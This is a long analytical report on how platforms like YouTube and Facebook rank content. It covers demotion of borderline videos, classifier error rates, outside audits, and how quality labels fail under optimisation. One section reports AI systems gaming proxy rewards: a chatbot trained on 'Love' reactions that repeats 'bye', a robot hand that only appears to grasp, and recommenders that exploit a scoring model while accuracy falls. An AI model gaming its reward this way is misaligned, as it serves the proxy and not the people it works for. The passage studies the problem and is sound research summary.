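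Averaged over all five systems, political polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they became cooler towards their own. The researchers compare this with the 2.1 points in the experiment on X, but that figure covers only warmth towards the other party. A change this small is typical, as Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking usually move broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

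The time that people actively spent on each platform changed by seconds:

| Platform | Change per day |
|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.37 minutes (22 seconds) |
| Reddit | −0.20 minutes (12 seconds) |
| X | +0.32 minutes (19 seconds) |

The increase on X is the most interesting result for a platform choosing its weights. If X's ranking had already maximized time on the site, any change would have reduced it. The increase suggests that X could have had more use and less hostility at once. However, Diverse Approval significantly reduced time on X. The extension also measured only desktop use, so people may have shifted some of the extra 19 seconds from their phones.

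The much larger fall on Facebook in the toxicity experiment probably has something to do with what replaced the hidden posts. When a post is hidden, the user sees whatever happened to come next, whereas most of these systems choose a replacement. The earlier volunteers were also heavy desktop users.

People liked the new feeds slightly less, with an index of positive experiences falling by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Add News was also one of the two systems that significantly reduced polarisation, so a platform that judged it by user experience alone would have rejected it. The second system was Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which had no significant effect on experience. Seven of the study's ten main outcomes, including well-being and knowledge of the news, did not change significantly.

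### What a browser extension can show about a platform's ranking

An extension alters a feed that already includes the platform's own quality penalties. The 9% fall in time on Facebook is therefore the effect of hiding additional posts, and it doesn't measure how Facebook's existing penalties affect engagement. Those penalties may be substantial. In a 2020 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, people who switched to a chronological feed on Facebook saw 70% more material from untrustworthy sources.

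Researchers using an extension also see only the posts that the platform sends to the browser. They don't see the engagement predictions, the quality scores or the weights, so they can't test what would happen if $w$ rose from 0.1 to 0.2. A platform could replace a demoted post with the best of thousands of candidates, so it might lose less engagement than the extensions did.

The platform has no record of what the extension has done, which makes the effect on users easier to interpret. In the toxicity experiment, the platforms kept offering almost equally toxic material to both groups, with average scores of 0.064 and 0.063, so the difference between the groups came from the extension hiding some of it. If a platform made the change itself, its models would also train on the resulting clicks, which could shift their predictions.

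*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the researchers' post about their three-platform experiment, argues that a platform would see larger effects because it could change feeds on phones, people who became less polarised would share less polarising material, and creators would adapt to the new ranking. The first two arguments are plausible, but creators might instead learn to score well on the classifier without becoming more constructive. An experiment on a few thousand viewers gives creators no reason to do either, so it can't show which they would do.

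Outsiders can study a platform's ranking more directly by comparing it with a chronological feed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this for Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* and found that its ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other side. Their comparison covers the whole ranking, so it doesn't show which prediction or weight was responsible.

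Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders build complete feeds. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers wrote their own ranking algorithms and tested them on 2,000 users for eight weeks around the 2024 election. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*, people with the engagement-based feed saw 57.3% more political posts after the election than people with the chronological one. Researchers who write the formula can vary any weight, but their results measure only the effect of that formula on Bluesky's users. To learn what a higher weight on quality would do on YouTube or Facebook, someone inside the company has to raise that weight for a random group of users and wait longer than two weeks.

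## Error rates, thresholds and staged rollout

A platform can demote only the videos that its model flags, whatever weight the platform gives to quality. Some flagged videos are harmless, and the flagging threshold determines how many.

### Why a rare category is hard to flag

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 videos are borderline, a prevalence of 1%. The quality model gives each video a score, and engineers choose a threshold above which the platform treats a video as borderline. With a low threshold, the model might find 90% of the borderline videos (its recall) and wrongly flag 2% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). A higher threshold might lower recall to 60% and the false-positive rate to 0.2%.

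| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline videos flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Borderline videos missed | 100 | 400 |
| Harmless videos flagged | 1,980 | 198 |
| Precision | 31% | 75% |

With the lenient threshold, more than two-thirds of the flagged videos are harmless, even though the model correctly classifies 98% of harmless videos. The strict threshold flags 1,782 fewer harmless videos but misses 300 more borderline ones. Engineers would need a better model to get both high recall and high precision.

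The effect of prevalence follows from the formula for precision, where $\pi$ is prevalence, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

If only 0.1% of videos were borderline, the strict threshold would flag 60 of them along with about 200 harmless videos, and precision would fall from 75% to 23%. In a targeted pool where 20% of videos are borderline, precision at the same threshold would be almost 99%. Engineers who measured precision only on that pool would badly underestimate how many harmless videos the model would flag across the whole site.

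### Why demotion can tolerate more mistakes

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that removing a harmful video prevents 10 units of harm, and removing a harmless one causes 90. If $p$ is the probability that a video is harmful, removal does more good than harm when

$$10p>90(1-p)$$

or when $p$ is above 0.9. A demoted video is still available to subscribers and people who search for it. Demotion might therefore prevent only 7 units of harm when the video is harmful, but also cause only 7 when it is harmless. In that case it does more good than harm whenever $p$ is above 0.5.

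These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on demotion reducing the harm from mistakes by more than it reduces the benefit. That seems likely on YouTube, where a wrong removal can affect a whole channel. According to Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025), an uploader usually gets a warning for the first violation and strikes for later ones. The first strike brings a one-week suspension, the second a two-week suspension, and a third within 90 days ends the channel. Google also argues that changing the order of content is often more proportionate than removing it, because removal can threaten freedom of expression.

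Meta accepted a similar tradeoff when it allowed about 40% of demotions to be wrong in its test of the question about returning.

Human review complicates the comparison. YouTube's systems remove some videos automatically and send others to moderators, who confirm or reject the suspected violation. If moderators reviewed all 2,880 videos flagged with the lenient threshold and judged each one correctly, they would remove 900 and clear the other 1,980. A model with a precision of 31% can therefore lead to accurate removals if the platform can pay for the reviews. However, YouTube also uses a model to demote borderline content. Nobody has rated most of the videos this model judges, so its mistakes affect the ranking directly.

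Mistaken demotions are also harder to notice than mistaken removals. An uploader can see that a video is gone and can appeal, but a drop in recommendations looks much like a drop in interest. A platform that relied on complaints to find its mistakes would probably undercount them.

### YouTube's rollout, 2019 to 2021

In a staged rollout, a platform applies a ranking change to a few items, users or countries, then expands it when measurements show that it is accurate enough. In January 2019, YouTube said that its change would at first affect recommendations of "a very small set of videos in the United States". It planned to add more countries "as our systems become more accurate". By March 2021, according to YouTube, the change covered every market where the company operated.

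Starting small lets a platform use a strict threshold and flag more videos as the model improves. If better training raised recall in the example from 60% to 80% while the false-positive rate stayed at 0.2%, the model would flag 200 more borderline videos and the same number of harmless ones as before. Precision would rise to 80%. YouTube has not published how accurate the model had to be before it added a country, or how accurate the model was when the rollout reached every country.

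A platform can measure precision fairly cheaply. If raters check 400 flagged videos and consider 300 of them borderline, precision is 75%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Measuring recall is harder because raters also have to find the videos the model missed. The random sample of 10,000 videos described earlier would cost $225,000 to rate and contain about 100 borderline ones. If the model had flagged 60 of those, recall would be 60%, give or take 10 points.

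Platforms therefore probably know more about the harmless videos they demote than about the borderline ones they miss. Goodrow acknowledged the misses in passing on YouTube's blog in 2021, when he wrote that someone watching a video about COVID-19 vaccines would not see misleading videos recommended beside it, "to the extent that our system can detect them".

### Measuring again in each language and country

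A model that works well in one country may work badly in another. Speech recognition may produce poor transcripts in languages with less training data, and the model may fail to recognise local rumours, slang or politicians. Raters may struggle too. In 2019 all of YouTube's raters and experts were in the United States, and few Americans could have judged a Portuguese video about a Brazilian election. A creator's reputation is also harder to research where fewer independent sources cover local channels.

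Suppose YouTube applied a threshold chosen for English to a language in which 0.5% of videos are borderline. If the model found only 30% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless videos, it would flag 150 borderline videos and 995 harmless ones in every 100,000. Precision would be 13%, and engineers could not detect this from the English results alone.

Before each extension, a platform would need to measure prevalence, recall and the false-positive rate again. It would also need to check how well local raters agree and whether the model's probabilities are still calibrated. Google says YouTube is available in over 80 languages. Rating 10,000 random videos in each would cost about $18 million at the same cost per video, if YouTube could find enough raters. Even that would not cover differences between countries that share a language, such as Spain and Mexico.

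In its 2025 risk report, Google acknowledges that its algorithms may be less well trained in some languages, dialects and vernaculars than in others. After reviewing Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, it concluded that some of this risk remained in all five. Each service develops its own models and thresholds, and Google has begun using its Gemini language model to help moderate content across languages. Google reports that 91% of automated moderation decisions on Maps were accurate in the second half of 2024, but an average like that can hide poor results in a language with few users. Google is discussing moderation here, but a model for borderline content would have the same problems.

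### Facebook's gaps in at-risk countries

An undated internal Facebook document, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes the problem more directly. A team working on violence in society wanted to reduce inflammatory content and misinformation in what Facebook called "At-Risk Countries" at times of heightened tension. The team wrote that both fact-checking and classifier coverage had gaps in those countries.

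Facebook had already stopped raising posts in the ranking based on a model of further sharing if it had classified them as civic or health-related. This protection applied only to posts that the classifier recognised, and the team knew that the civic classifier did "not have high coverage in many At-Risk countries".

The team proposed testing three measures that did not require Facebook to understand a post:

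- a speed limit on posts that were moving quickly from one person's share to the next
- a demotion of posts that had already passed through at least two shares
- the removal of the sharing model from the ranking of all posts, whatever their subject

The test would run for a month on 4% of users in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, with 3% divided among the three measures and 1% in a control group. The team planned to track inflammatory content, misinformation and sessions, among other things. According to the *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, measures of this kind had the highest recall against content that could lead to violence in crises such as those in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

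A limit on sharing can have high recall, but its precision could be very low. It slows an inflammatory rumour in a language that the classifier doesn't know, but also an accurate flood warning that people are sharing just as quickly. The team considered such measures easier to defend because they change how posts spread instead of judging individual posts. This is a sensible argument for a temporary response to a crisis, when missing a dangerous post may do far more harm than delaying a harmless one. The argument is weaker when the limits are a substitute for building classifiers in those languages, since that leaves users there with a cruder system than Americans have.

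### Whether the programme still runs in 2026

Recent documents give only indirect evidence that YouTube still demotes borderline content. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to report on the risks their services create. Google's 2025 report, published that December, covers July 2024 to June 2025. It describes using YouTube's recommendations to elevate "high-quality voices". It also says that removal alone is not enough to deal with harmful content that comes close to YouTube's policy lines. That passage names raising high-quality content and setting a higher standard for creators in YouTube's partner programme as measures, but doesn't mention demotion.

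Google's more recent *Report March 2026* (2026), submitted under the EU's code on disinformation, still lists YouTube's commitment to promote high-quality content and curb the spread of harmful misinformation. Google repeated some answers from its previous report because it had no new information to share.

These statements suggest that the policy continues in some form. They don't confirm that raters still label borderline videos, that a model trained on those labels still demotes the videos, or that YouTube has kept its 2021 target. YouTube's survey about AI slop shows that the company was still collecting quality judgements in March 2026, but from viewers rather than raters.

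Changes in the wording of risk reports are also a poor guide to changes in the ranking. Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports* describes subtle shifts in how American platforms wrote about misinformation in their 2025 reports. Tech Policy Press' *Platforms report to EU regulators under DSA* points out that the American government had been attacking the DSA as a tool of censorship. A company in that position might drop a contentious term and keep the model behind it. Repeated wording doesn't show that the ranking stayed the same, either. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the European civil-society groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive evolution in the second set of published risk reports.

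### What the 70% figure counts

YouTube's best-known evidence for the programme is a 70% fall in watch time for borderline videos recommended to viewers in the United States from channels they did not subscribe to. YouTube's leaflet leaves out the word "borderline", so it appears to claim a 70% fall for all recommended videos from such channels. The fuller wording on YouTube's blog makes clear that the omission is a mistake.

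The 70% figure leaves out borderline videos found through search, subscriptions or links from other sites. By 2021, according to Goodrow, most views of borderline content came from sources it leaves out. Suppose Americans had watched 100 hours of this content before the change, 40 of them through recommendations of videos from channels they did not subscribe to. If nothing else changed, a 70% fall would reduce those 40 hours to 12 and total viewing to 72 hours, a drop of 28%. That would still be an achievement, since YouTube had promised only to change its recommendations.

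YouTube has not explained how it decided which videos to count. It already had a classifier that scored every video, so using the classifier would have been the easiest method. But if the same classifier chose the videos to demote and counted the results, the count would leave out every borderline video that the classifier missed. Suppose it recognised videos responsible for 600 of 1,000 hours of borderline viewing:

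| Borderline videos | Hours before | Hours after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised by the classifier | 600 | 180 | −70% |
| Missed by the classifier | 400 | 400 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 580 | −42% |

YouTube would report a fall of 70% although the true fall was 42%. The true fall would be smaller still if some of the missed videos took the places of the demoted ones. It would be 63% if the classifier recognised 90% of borderline viewing. If the reported figure came from a classifier, readers therefore need to know the classifier's recall to interpret it.

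YouTube uses a better method for videos that break its rules. Reviewers check a sample of videos, including ones that its systems have not flagged, and the company estimates what share of all views went to videos that broke the rules. It calls this share the violative view rate and has published it since 2021. Google puts the current rate at about 0.1%. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, called the method "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound". Counting views also gives more weight to mistakes that reach more people. If YouTube removes two videos within a day, one may have had 100 views and the other a million.

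YouTube also uses views to define its target for borderline content. In 2021, it said it wanted borderline views from recommendations to stay below 0.5% of all views on the site. It reported that consumption of borderline content through recommendations was "significantly below 1%", but did not say it had reached the target. The target is looser than 0.5% of recommended views would be, because all views include those that did not come from recommendations. If recommendations produced 70% of views, the target would allow about 0.7% of recommended views to be borderline.

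Even a small percentage of videos can account for a lot of viewing. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) cites YouTube's figure of one billion hours watched every day. If borderline videos had the same average viewing time as others, 0.5% of videos would account for five million hours a day.

YouTube could check the target the same way it measures the violative view rate. To measure a share of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points, raters would have to judge the videos behind about 19,000 randomly chosen views. With nine opinions on each video and the pay assumed earlier, this would cost about $430,000. If YouTube published the result and the questions raters were asked, outsiders would no longer have to guess what its classifier missed.

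### An outside count of conspiracy videos

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) tested YouTube's claim in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* by collecting more than eight million recommendations between October 2018 and February 2020. Each day, their software started from the latest video on each of more than 1,000 popular news and information channels and recorded the first 20 watch-next recommendations. It used American internet addresses and did not log in, so the recommendations were not personalised. The researchers kept the 1,000 videos YouTube recommended most often each day.

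The researchers could not see which videos YouTube considered borderline, so they built a classifier for conspiracy theories. It used each video's transcript, title, description, tags and comments. They trained it on about 1,100 videos and tested it on 340 others that they had labelled by hand. Its precision was 78% and its recall 86%.

Those figures have the prevalence problem described above. The researchers chose test videos spread evenly across the range of classifier scores. On YouTube, low scores are probably far more common, so low-scoring conspiracy videos could make up a larger share of those the classifier misses than in the test. To allow for false alarms, the researchers weighted each flagged video by the probability that it was conspiratorial. They did not correct for missed videos, so they considered their estimates conservative.

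Conspiracy videos' share of recommendations peaked at almost 10% around the end of 2018, shortly before YouTube's announcement. It began to fall steadily in April 2019 and briefly reached 3% around the start of June, then rose again. YouTube claimed a 50% fall in watch time that June and a 70% fall in December. Faddoul and colleagues considered these figures mostly consistent with their own data.

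By their second measure, which gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, conspiracy videos were only 40% less common at the end of the study than when YouTube announced the change. This doesn't disprove the 70% figure, which measures watch time on borderline content rather than recommendations of conspiracy videos. Both comparisons may overstate the effect of the change if they start from the unusually high level at the end of 2018, since some of the decline might have happened anyway.

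The ten channels that had supplied more than 20% of recommended conspiracy videos before April 2019 later supplied less than 0.5%. The share from five other channels rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. Faddoul and colleagues concluded that YouTube applied the policy mostly by selecting whole channels, and that channels mixing conspiracies with legitimate videos benefited.

That is plausible for the ten channels that almost disappeared, but the evidence about the five that rose is weaker. Those five included Fox News and the Science Channel. Viewers' comments supplied about half of the classifier's evidence, and a sober documentary about reported UFO sightings could attract comments about aliens and government secrets. The researchers acknowledged that the classifier sometimes mistook videos debunking conspiracies for conspiracy videos.

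The researchers found few recommended videos about flat-earth theories, miracle cures or the September 11 attacks, the three examples in YouTube's announcement. Videos about other conspiracies, such as QAnon, were recommended more often. This would fit a rollout that began with a small set of well-known subjects. But the researchers had no data on how many videos on each subject existed, so they could not tell how much of the difference came from YouTube's ranking.

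In *What's "Up Next"?*, Matamoros-Fernández, Gray and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test from Australia in March and April 2020. Each day they took 20 recently uploaded videos for each of the search terms "coronavirus", "feminism" and "beauty". From each one, they followed the top five recommendations through three steps, which produced up to 3,100 recommendations per term each day. They found signs that YouTube was boosting authoritative outlets, but it still recommended misleading and controversial videos.

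### Volunteers and election sceptics

Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, used reports from volunteers instead of a classifier. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 volunteers used its browser extension and reported 3,362 videos they regretted watching. YouTube had recommended the videos in 71% of the reports.

We can learn little from that percentage alone, because recommendations already accounted for about 70% of viewing time. Mozilla also made a more useful comparison, finding that volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for. But that may be because people are more forgiving of videos they chose themselves.

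Mozilla did not define regret, and volunteers reported everything from election conspiracies to a sexual parody of a children's film. Research assistants at the University of Exeter judged the videos against YouTube's rules and estimated that 12.2% either should not be on YouTube or should not be recommended. Mozilla thought many of the others might be borderline but could not check, because YouTube does not disclose how it classifies such content.

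The rate of reports was 60% higher in countries where English is not a primary language. This is consistent with YouTube's systems working best in English, and much of the study took place before the rollout reached every market. However, the volunteers were not a representative sample of any country. Those in Brazil, for example, may have watched different videos from those in the United States or been more willing to report them.

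In *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden*, Bisbee, Brown and colleagues (2022) recorded the personalised recommendations YouTube gave 361 Americans, recruited through Facebook advertisements, between 29 October and 8 December 2020. Participants logged in to their own accounts, began with a randomly assigned video and followed a fixed rule for 20 steps, such as always clicking the second recommendation. Because participants did not choose what to click, differences in what they saw reflected YouTube's use of their past activity.

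Each person saw about 410 recommendations. YouTube showed the people most sceptical of the election's legitimacy about eight more videos on election fraud than it showed the least sceptical. Most of the difference came from videos that either endorsed Donald Trump's false claims or reported them neutrally. Videos endorsing the claims were significantly more common in recommendations to people specifically worried that officials were counting fraudulent ballots and discarding valid ones.

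Eight videos in 410 is a small difference, and the participants were not a random sample of Americans. The result still matters for the 0.5% target, because that target is an average over all viewers. YouTube could meet the target while recommending much more borderline content to the people most likely to believe it.

### Why the audits disagree

These studies measured different things. The table also includes Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, which used the same fixed-click method to study the political leaning of recommendations.

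| Audit | Who received the recommendations | What the researchers counted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faddoul and colleagues | Software in the US, not logged in | Conspiracy videos | A large fall, then a partial rebound |
| Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues | Software in Australia, not logged in | The videos and channels recommended most often on three subjects | More authoritative outlets, but misleading videos remained |
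| Mozilla | Volunteers in 91 countries | Videos they regretted | 71% of reports concerned recommendations |
| Bisbee and colleagues | 361 logged-in Americans | Videos about election fraud | About eight more for the most sceptical |
| Brookings | 527 YouTube users | Increasingly narrow and extreme political videos | 14 users, about 3%, saw this pattern |

Researchers who count the same thing can get different answers. *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) tested this with "sock puppets", automated browsers that imitate users. Each watched 32 videos, either popular ones or little-known ones from fringe communities. It then opened a starting video, also either popular or fringe, and followed recommendations for ten steps. The starting video affected the recommendations much more than the 32 earlier ones did.

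An audit that starts from a BBC report will therefore tend to find different recommendations from one that starts from a little-known conspiracy video. Chandio and colleagues consider such choices one reason earlier studies contradicted each other, with some finding that YouTube favoured mainstream videos and others that it favoured niche and extreme ones. Both starting points are valid, but starting from news channels shows what YouTube recommends to a general audience, while starting from conspiracy videos shows what it recommends to someone who has already found one.

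Chandio and colleagues found that auditors could use browser cookies instead of a real account to identify a sock puppet, and did not need to play each training video to the end. But a sock puppet trained on 32 videos is still not equivalent to a real user with years of viewing history.

Researchers can study real viewing by asking people to donate their watch histories. As Brookings explains, these histories combine what YouTube offered with what people chose. If someone watches more and more extreme videos, YouTube may have recommended them, or the person may have picked them from a varied list. Clicking by a fixed rule separates the two, but it leaves out how a person's choices influence the next recommendations, which matters in ordinary use. It could therefore miss an effect that builds up over months.

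Averages can also hide a problem that affects few people. Suppose that 1,000 viewers each receive 410 recommendations, and 0.5% of the total, or 2,050, are borderline. If these were spread evenly, each viewer would receive about two. If YouTube showed them all to just 30 viewers, each of those viewers would receive about 68, or one recommendation in six. The overall rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, an audit of typical users would probably find almost nothing, while an audit of those 30 viewers would find a serious problem.

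## How quality labels fail once ranking depends on them

A quality model can do well on a fixed set of test videos and still fail once a platform ranks by its scores. Ranking puts the highest-scoring videos at the top, including those the model scored too high by mistake. Creators adapt to whatever the platform rewards, and most new data comes from videos the platform already chose to show. Much of this falls under Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

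### Labels that measure something else

Raters who are short of time rely on a speaker's reputation instead of checking every claim. YouTube says its raters assess the quality of information in each channel or video, and a judgement about a whole channel is even weaker evidence about any one claim. Reputation is a useful proxy for accuracy as long as accurate videos mostly come from reputable speakers. Once the ranking rewards reputation, a channel can raise its scores by hiring a doctor to read the same script.

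Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to give answers that users were likely to mark with a "Love" reaction. Users had often given that reaction to messages like "bye, sending love!", presumably because they liked a warm goodbye at the end of a conversation. In the most strongly trained version, the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said it repeatedly.

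The choice of label also affects which user behaviours increase. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares two rewards in live tests of Kuaishou's recommender: a reward model that combined several objectives, and a reward based mainly on watch time. On the main app, the reward model raised comments by 15.5% and time in the app by 0.27%, while the watch-time reward raised them by 0.9% and 0.30%. The two versions also trained on different samples, so the label may not explain the whole difference.

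A platform can check whether its quality labels are a misleading proxy by having experts judge what the labels are meant to measure. For example, doctors could check the claims in a random sample of 400 health videos that general raters had scored highly. If they found false claims in 40, the platform could estimate that about 10% of its highly rated health videos contained false claims, and it could look for what those 40 had in common. This method works only for questions that experts can answer.

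### Why the top video is overrated

Suppose now that the labels measure the right thing, but each score contains some random error. Let true quality have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the error have the same spread and be independent of quality. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score will be about

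$$3.24\times1.41\approx4.6$$

Gao and colleagues give the formula for how much of a score is real. With averages of 0, it is

$$\text{expected quality}=\text{score}\times\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality}+\text{variance of error}}$$

Here the fraction is one half, so the top-scoring video has a true quality of only about 2.3. It reached the top partly because it is good and partly because its error happened to be large and positive. The overstatement grows with the number of videos the platform can choose from:

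| Videos | Top score | True quality of that video | Quality of the truly best video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Ranking by the score is still much better than choosing at random, which would give an average quality of 0. By the same arithmetic, the videos with the worst scores are on average less bad than they look, so a platform that demotes videos in proportion to their scores will tend to demote these too much.

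In *Calibration Matters*, Fan, Si and Zhang (2022) found this problem in advertising. In their simplest example, two ads each have a true click rate of 0.5, and a model predicts either 0.4 or 0.6 for each with equal probability. The predictions are right on average. But when the platform picks the ad with the higher prediction, that prediction is 0.6 three times out of four, so it averages 0.55. On a large set of real advertising data, predictions for the selected ads were consistently more than 3% too high unless the researchers corrected them.

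One remedy is to let one model choose the ads and a second model estimate their click rates, since the second model is unlikely to make the same random errors. Fan and colleagues rejected this because it would double the cost of running the system. Instead, they moved every prediction towards the average, by an amount that depends on how much the predictions change when engineers retrain the model. This corrects the winning ad's estimated click rate but leaves the ads in the same order. In a value formula, where the quality score competes with predicted engagement, the same correction could also change the ranking. A video with a quality score of 4.6 could outrank a much more engaging video that it would not outrank with a score of 2.3.

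Averaging several models (an ensemble) can improve the choice itself. If four models made independent errors as large as those in the example, averaging them would cut the error variance to a quarter and raise the top video's true quality from 2.3 to 2.9. But models trained on the same raters' labels also share those raters' mistakes. If half of the error variance is shared, the top video's true quality reaches only about 2.5 with four models and can't exceed 2.65 with any number of them.

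### When higher scores mean lower quality

With random error of this kind, a higher score still means higher quality on average. Gao and colleagues showed that a reward model can fail more badly. Asking people to judge the results at every stage would have been too expensive, so the researchers treated a large reward model's scores as the truth. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers written by a language model, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those comparisons. They then chose answers by the smaller models' scores and measured how the large model's scores changed.

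At first both scores rose. As the researchers optimised harder, the small model's score kept rising while the true score fell. When they picked the best-scoring of *n* answers, which closely resembles ranking, the true score followed the curve

$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selection departs from what the language model would normally write, $\alpha$ is the initial benefit of selecting, and $\beta$ is how quickly that benefit wears off. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.2 for $\beta$, the best of 10 answers has a true score of 0.90, the best of 1,000 has 1.25, and the best of 60,000 has 1.16. The researchers chose the form of the curve using up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

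The paper attributes the decline mainly to answers that were unlike those in the small reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in every example a model saw, it may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger reward models lost their accuracy more slowly, and more training data generally helped. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping the training earlier, so it did not help. The experiments treated another model's scores as the truth, so they don't measure the damage from labels that misrepresent what people want.

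*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same pattern in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and fits one of Gao and colleagues' curves to it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "over-optimisation" only when raising the measured reward lowers the true one. By that definition, the drop from 4.6 to 2.3 in the earlier example is not over-optimisation, because the platform still gains by choosing higher scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a reward model must be reliable where optimisation will push, as well as on existing labels. For a quality model, that means the very top and bottom of the ranking, from which a random test set contains few videos.

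### The same failure in recommenders

A recommender can exploit a faulty score, though it has less room to do so than a language model because it can only choose among items that exist. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to recommend products and compared several rewards on Amazon data for industrial products. The shopper's actual next choice was among the top ten recommendations 17.1% of the time when the models were rewarded only for naming that choice, and 5.9% of the time when they were rewarded for naming something similar.

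A third reward came from the scores of an older recommender called SASRec. The model trained on this reward succeeded 8.9% of the time, compared with 10.9% for SASRec itself. During training, the similarity reward and the SASRec reward both kept rising while accuracy fell.

In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on SASRec's scores for Amazon beauty products. The model's success rate barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%, but the number of different products it ranked first across 15,750 shoppers fell from 1,317 to 837, a failure that an accuracy score would miss. SASRec itself ranked 3,407 different products first for the same shoppers.

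To find the cause, the researchers split each score into the product's average across many shoppers and the current shopper's difference from that average. A model trained only on the averages ranked 32 different products first, while one trained only on the differences ranked 1,830 first. Subtracting each product's average therefore restored the variety, although the success rate slipped to 8.1%. A platform could try this with a survey model, whose predictions vary from viewer to viewer. It would not work for a quality score that is the same for everyone, because subtracting the average would give every item a score of zero.

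Reward training can make recommenders miss more of the right items, but this loss is not inevitable. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) proves that optimising for the true probability of each choice would not reduce the success rate. In practice, training uses only one observed choice per shopper history, adjusts scores only for the products it samples, and relies on one network for all users.

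### Capping the score's influence

The simplest protection is to give the score less weight. In the chatbot experiment, a version with a moderate weight on predicted "Love" reactions still used "bye" more often, in 2.0% of answers. However, the researchers did not see it repeat the word. They considered testing different weights an effective way to limit the problem but not eliminate it.

At Tencent, adding an LLM judge's raw score had ruined the recommendations. Jiang and colleagues report that putting the score on the same scale as the business reward alone gave a success rate of 15.2% on office products, still below the 16.3% without a judge. The judge helped only once they also limited its influence.

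Another way to cap the influence of quality scores is to set a threshold. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes a system that makes personalised videos and optimises them for users' responses, provided they meet a minimum quality score. Scoring above the minimum gives a video no further advantage, so the system is less likely to exploit errors in the highest scores.

How much information a threshold loses depends on the kind of error in the scores. In the earlier example with 1,000 videos, about 79 would score above 2, and their true quality would average 1.3. The top-scoring video's true quality would average 2.3, so treating all 79 as equally good would lose information about quality. But if the highest scores come from videos that exploit the model, those scores contain little such information. A platform could tell which is the case by having raters check a sample from each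 part of the score range.

### Topics that change faster than ratings

YouTube says that misinformation "tends to shift and evolve rapidly", which is a problem for a model trained on last year's ratings. A new rumour may use words that don't appear in any of the training videos. The right label for an old claim can also change, as it did when health authorities revised their advice on masks.

New examples and changed labels need different remedies. Fan and colleagues designed their correction for models that score ads unlike those in their training data, but they assumed that similar ads would keep the same chance of being clicked. When expert advice changes, similar videos no longer keep the same ratings, so a platform has to withdraw or replace the old labels. Otherwise, its model will train on more old ratings of videos about masks than new ones.

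Gao and colleagues calculated how much a system could gain by regularly collecting new feedback and retraining its reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, the gain grows with the logarithm of the number of retraining rounds, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. These rounds reduce the damage from unfamiliar examples but not from random error.

Kuaishou's experience supports collecting feedback on what the current system recommends. When OneRec learned only from videos chosen by the older recommender, video views on the main app fell by 0.9% and comments by 5.0%, compared with the previous version. When it also learned from videos it had chosen itself, with about the same number of training examples, views rose by 0.7% and comments by 6.4%. Watch time improved in both cases, but by less in the second. This evidence is about viewers' behaviour, and ratings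 of accuracy would be more expensive to collect.

Fresh ratings of a random sample can reveal a new topic only if the sample contains it. Suppose one in 10,000 videos repeats a new rumour. A random sample of 2,000 videos has only an 18% chance of including one. If those videos attract 1% of all views, a random sample of 2,000 views would include about 20 views of them. Sampling by views is a much faster way to catch a rumour that has already spread, but it will miss one that is still small. A platform would also need to sample small languages separately, since they account for few views.

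### "Hate bait" and hostile commenters

Creators can change a video to suit the ranking, and their opponents can try to change how the model scores it. Facebook faced the second problem with its classifier for "hate bait", posts that don't strictly break its rules on hate speech but attract many hateful comments. According to Roose and colleagues, Facebook used the classifier to demote posts in groups but not on pages, where publishers post.

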